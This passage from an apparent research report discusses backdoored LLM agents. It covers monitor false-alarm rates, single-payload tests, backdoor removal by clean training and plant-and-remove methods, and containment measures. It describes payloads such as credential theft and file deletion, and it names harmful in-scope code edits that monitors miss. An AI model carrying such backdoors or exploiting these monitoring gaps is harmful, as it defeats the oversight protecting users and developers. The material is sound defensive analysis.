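Suppose a team's agents make 500 legitimate tool calls a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1.73 percent, the team should expect

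$$500 \times 0.0173 \approx 8.7$$

or about nine false alarms a day. With GPT-5 nano as the judge it would be three or four, and with the classifier alone about 82.

Nine a day is manageable, but nearly all of the alarms would be false. Let $p$ be the share of calls that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\Pr[\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}] = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

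If one call in 10,000 is malicious and the monitor catches every malicious call, about 0.6 percent of its alarms, or one in 174, are real attacks. People who have dismissed 173 false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm too. The team could have the monitor block every flagged call automatically, but that would interrupt legitimate work nine times a day.

#### Why one payload is not enough

All 3,181 malicious calls in the test contained the same command. The classifier doesn't read the conversation, so it received the same input 3,181 times and gave it the same score each time. Its 100 percent is therefore the result of a single test. A classifier that recognised only half of all possible payloads would have had an even chance of the same result.

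The test is more informative about the judge, which saw the command in thousands of different conversations and nearly always rejected it. But this shows only that the judge consistently rejects one rather blatant credential theft. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore give no margin of error for detection.

A better test would use many different payloads. If a monitor caught all $n$ independently chosen payloads, we could be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about $3/n$ of payloads of that kind. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent would take about 300 payloads. These should include harmful file edits, which the existing test lacked. Judging an edit requires analyzing what the code does as well as where the data goes.

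### Removing a backdoor

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data, which requires the weights and some computing power. Li and colleagues further trained a backdoored database agent on up to 3,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, and the attack still succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. This was a weak test, since the conversations had little to do with databases.

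Boisvert and colleagues used more relevant data. They started with heavily poisoned models and trained them on clean examples:

- The customer-service agent received 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Seventy were airline bookings and the rest were general tool calls. The attack success rate stayed above 90 percent.
- The web agent received data from the collection that the researchers had poisoned, with the poisoned samples removed. The attack success rate stayed at 100 percent.

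The models improved at their ordinary tasks, at least at first, so a developer would have thought the training was going well. For the customer-service agent, the main clean training changed the weights much more gently than the poisoning had. More forceful training might have removed more of the backdoor, but perhaps would have made ordinary performance somewhat worse.

These results agree with *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors survived safety training, and *Kerkoporta*, whose backdoors survived a short round of reinforcement learning. Clean training did remove most of the code-comment backdoor described earlier, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether the training has worked.

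#### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

In 2026, several groups tried a defense in which the defender trains a new backdoor into the model, then trains it out in the hope of removing any unknown backdoor with it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one backdoor can suppress others, but warns that attackers could use the same knowledge to design more resistant backdoors.

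Huang and colleagues tested the approach on agents that call tools. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and payloads such as deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. The procedure had three steps:

1. They trained a backdoor into the model to play the part of the attacker's.
2. They trained in a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload, which the defender would know.
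3. They trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared.

In 115 experiments, the second step alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the defender's payload instead, so stopping after this step could leave the model with a new danger.

The third step produced most of the remaining reduction in the original attack's success rate, which was below 5 percent afterward in 35 of 40 runs. The better of two training methods, which taught the model simply to carry on with the user's task, lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

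The researchers also planted two to four backdoors together. The second step erased only 36 percent of them, but after the third step, 19 of 21 backdoors succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

This is the most encouraging removal result for agents so far, but the test favoured the defender. The researchers built both backdoors using the same method and the same small set of triggers and payloads, and they trained the model to announce each trigger when it appeared. A real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's. The triggers also appeared only in the system message or the user's request, so the test did not cover triggers in tool results.

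Some trace of the backdoor may remain after treatment. When the researchers examined a treated model's activations, words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers, although the model behaved normally. They did not test whether later training could bring the attack back.

A similar method failed on a retriever, the component that finds documents for a search agent. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adapts a plant-and-remove defence from image models to a backdoored retriever. The defence removed the backdoor that the defender had planted but left much of the attacker's in place. Clean training also failed, with or without first deleting 30 percent of the weights. A retriever works quite differently from the language model that controls an agent, so these results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, but they do show that removing a known backdoor doesn't guarantee the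 removal of an unknown one.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that a treated model is clean. Most users would be safer replacing a suspect model with one from a source they trust. Removal is more useful to someone who has invested heavily in a model and has no clean copy.

### Containing the damage

A user can also limit what an agent can do, whether or not it has a backdoor. The user must control the agent's environment but does not need to know the trigger or payload. These limits also help against prompt injection and planted code.

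In a sandbox, such as a container, the agent works on an isolated copy of the project. If the agent deletes everything, the developer throws away the copy and starts again. If it changes the shell to record later commands, the change disappears with the container. A sandbox offers much less protection if the developer gives it access to her home directory or puts her passwords inside it.

Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do with the accounts and files it has. An agent fixing a leap-year bug needs to read and edit the date library, but it doesn't need to publish a release or open the company's other repositories. If the agent steals a credential that works for only one repository and expires in an hour, the attacker gains fairly little.

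Restricting network access makes it harder for a backdoored agent to send secrets out or let an attacker in. The user can block all connections or allow only a few, such as those to the site that supplies the project's packages. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent without open network access could still delete data, change permissions or email private content through an approved service. Every permitted connection therefore needs limits on what the agent can send through it.

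Model provenance is a record of where a model came from and who has changed it. A digital signature can show that a file is exactly what a named publisher released, which would expose later tampering with the weights or chat template. This matters for the compressed versions that volunteers publish because, as Pallakonda and colleagues note, whoever makes one has as much opportunity to add a backdoor as the original publisher. But a signature can't show that the publisher was honest or that its training data was clean.

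| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to the rest of the machine | Damage to anything inside, and harmful work that the user later accepts |
| Narrow permissions | Use of other accounts, files and systems | Misuse of the access the task requires |
| Restricted network access | Theft of data and remote control | Local damage, and misuse of permitted connections |
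| Model provenance | Tampering after release, and unknown publishers | A backdoor that was there when a trusted publisher signed the model |

Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with filtering, monitoring and ordinary computer security, since no single safeguard is enough. In a coding agent, this combination would stop or limit most of the tool-call payloads described in this report, including uploading keys, deleting files and opening remote access.

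None of these measures prevents a harmful edit within the permitted task. The developer of the date library has asked the agent to change the leap-year module, so it needs write access to that file. An edit that fixes the bug and adds a security flaw uses the same tool, file and permission as a legitimate fix. It sends nothing over the network and does no damage in the sandbox, and the harm begins only when she accepts the change and releases the library.

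Stopping this requires examining the code itself. Security tests and a second model can help, but they find only the flaws they can recognise. The CodeBreaker study of programmers suggested that human review is not dependable either.
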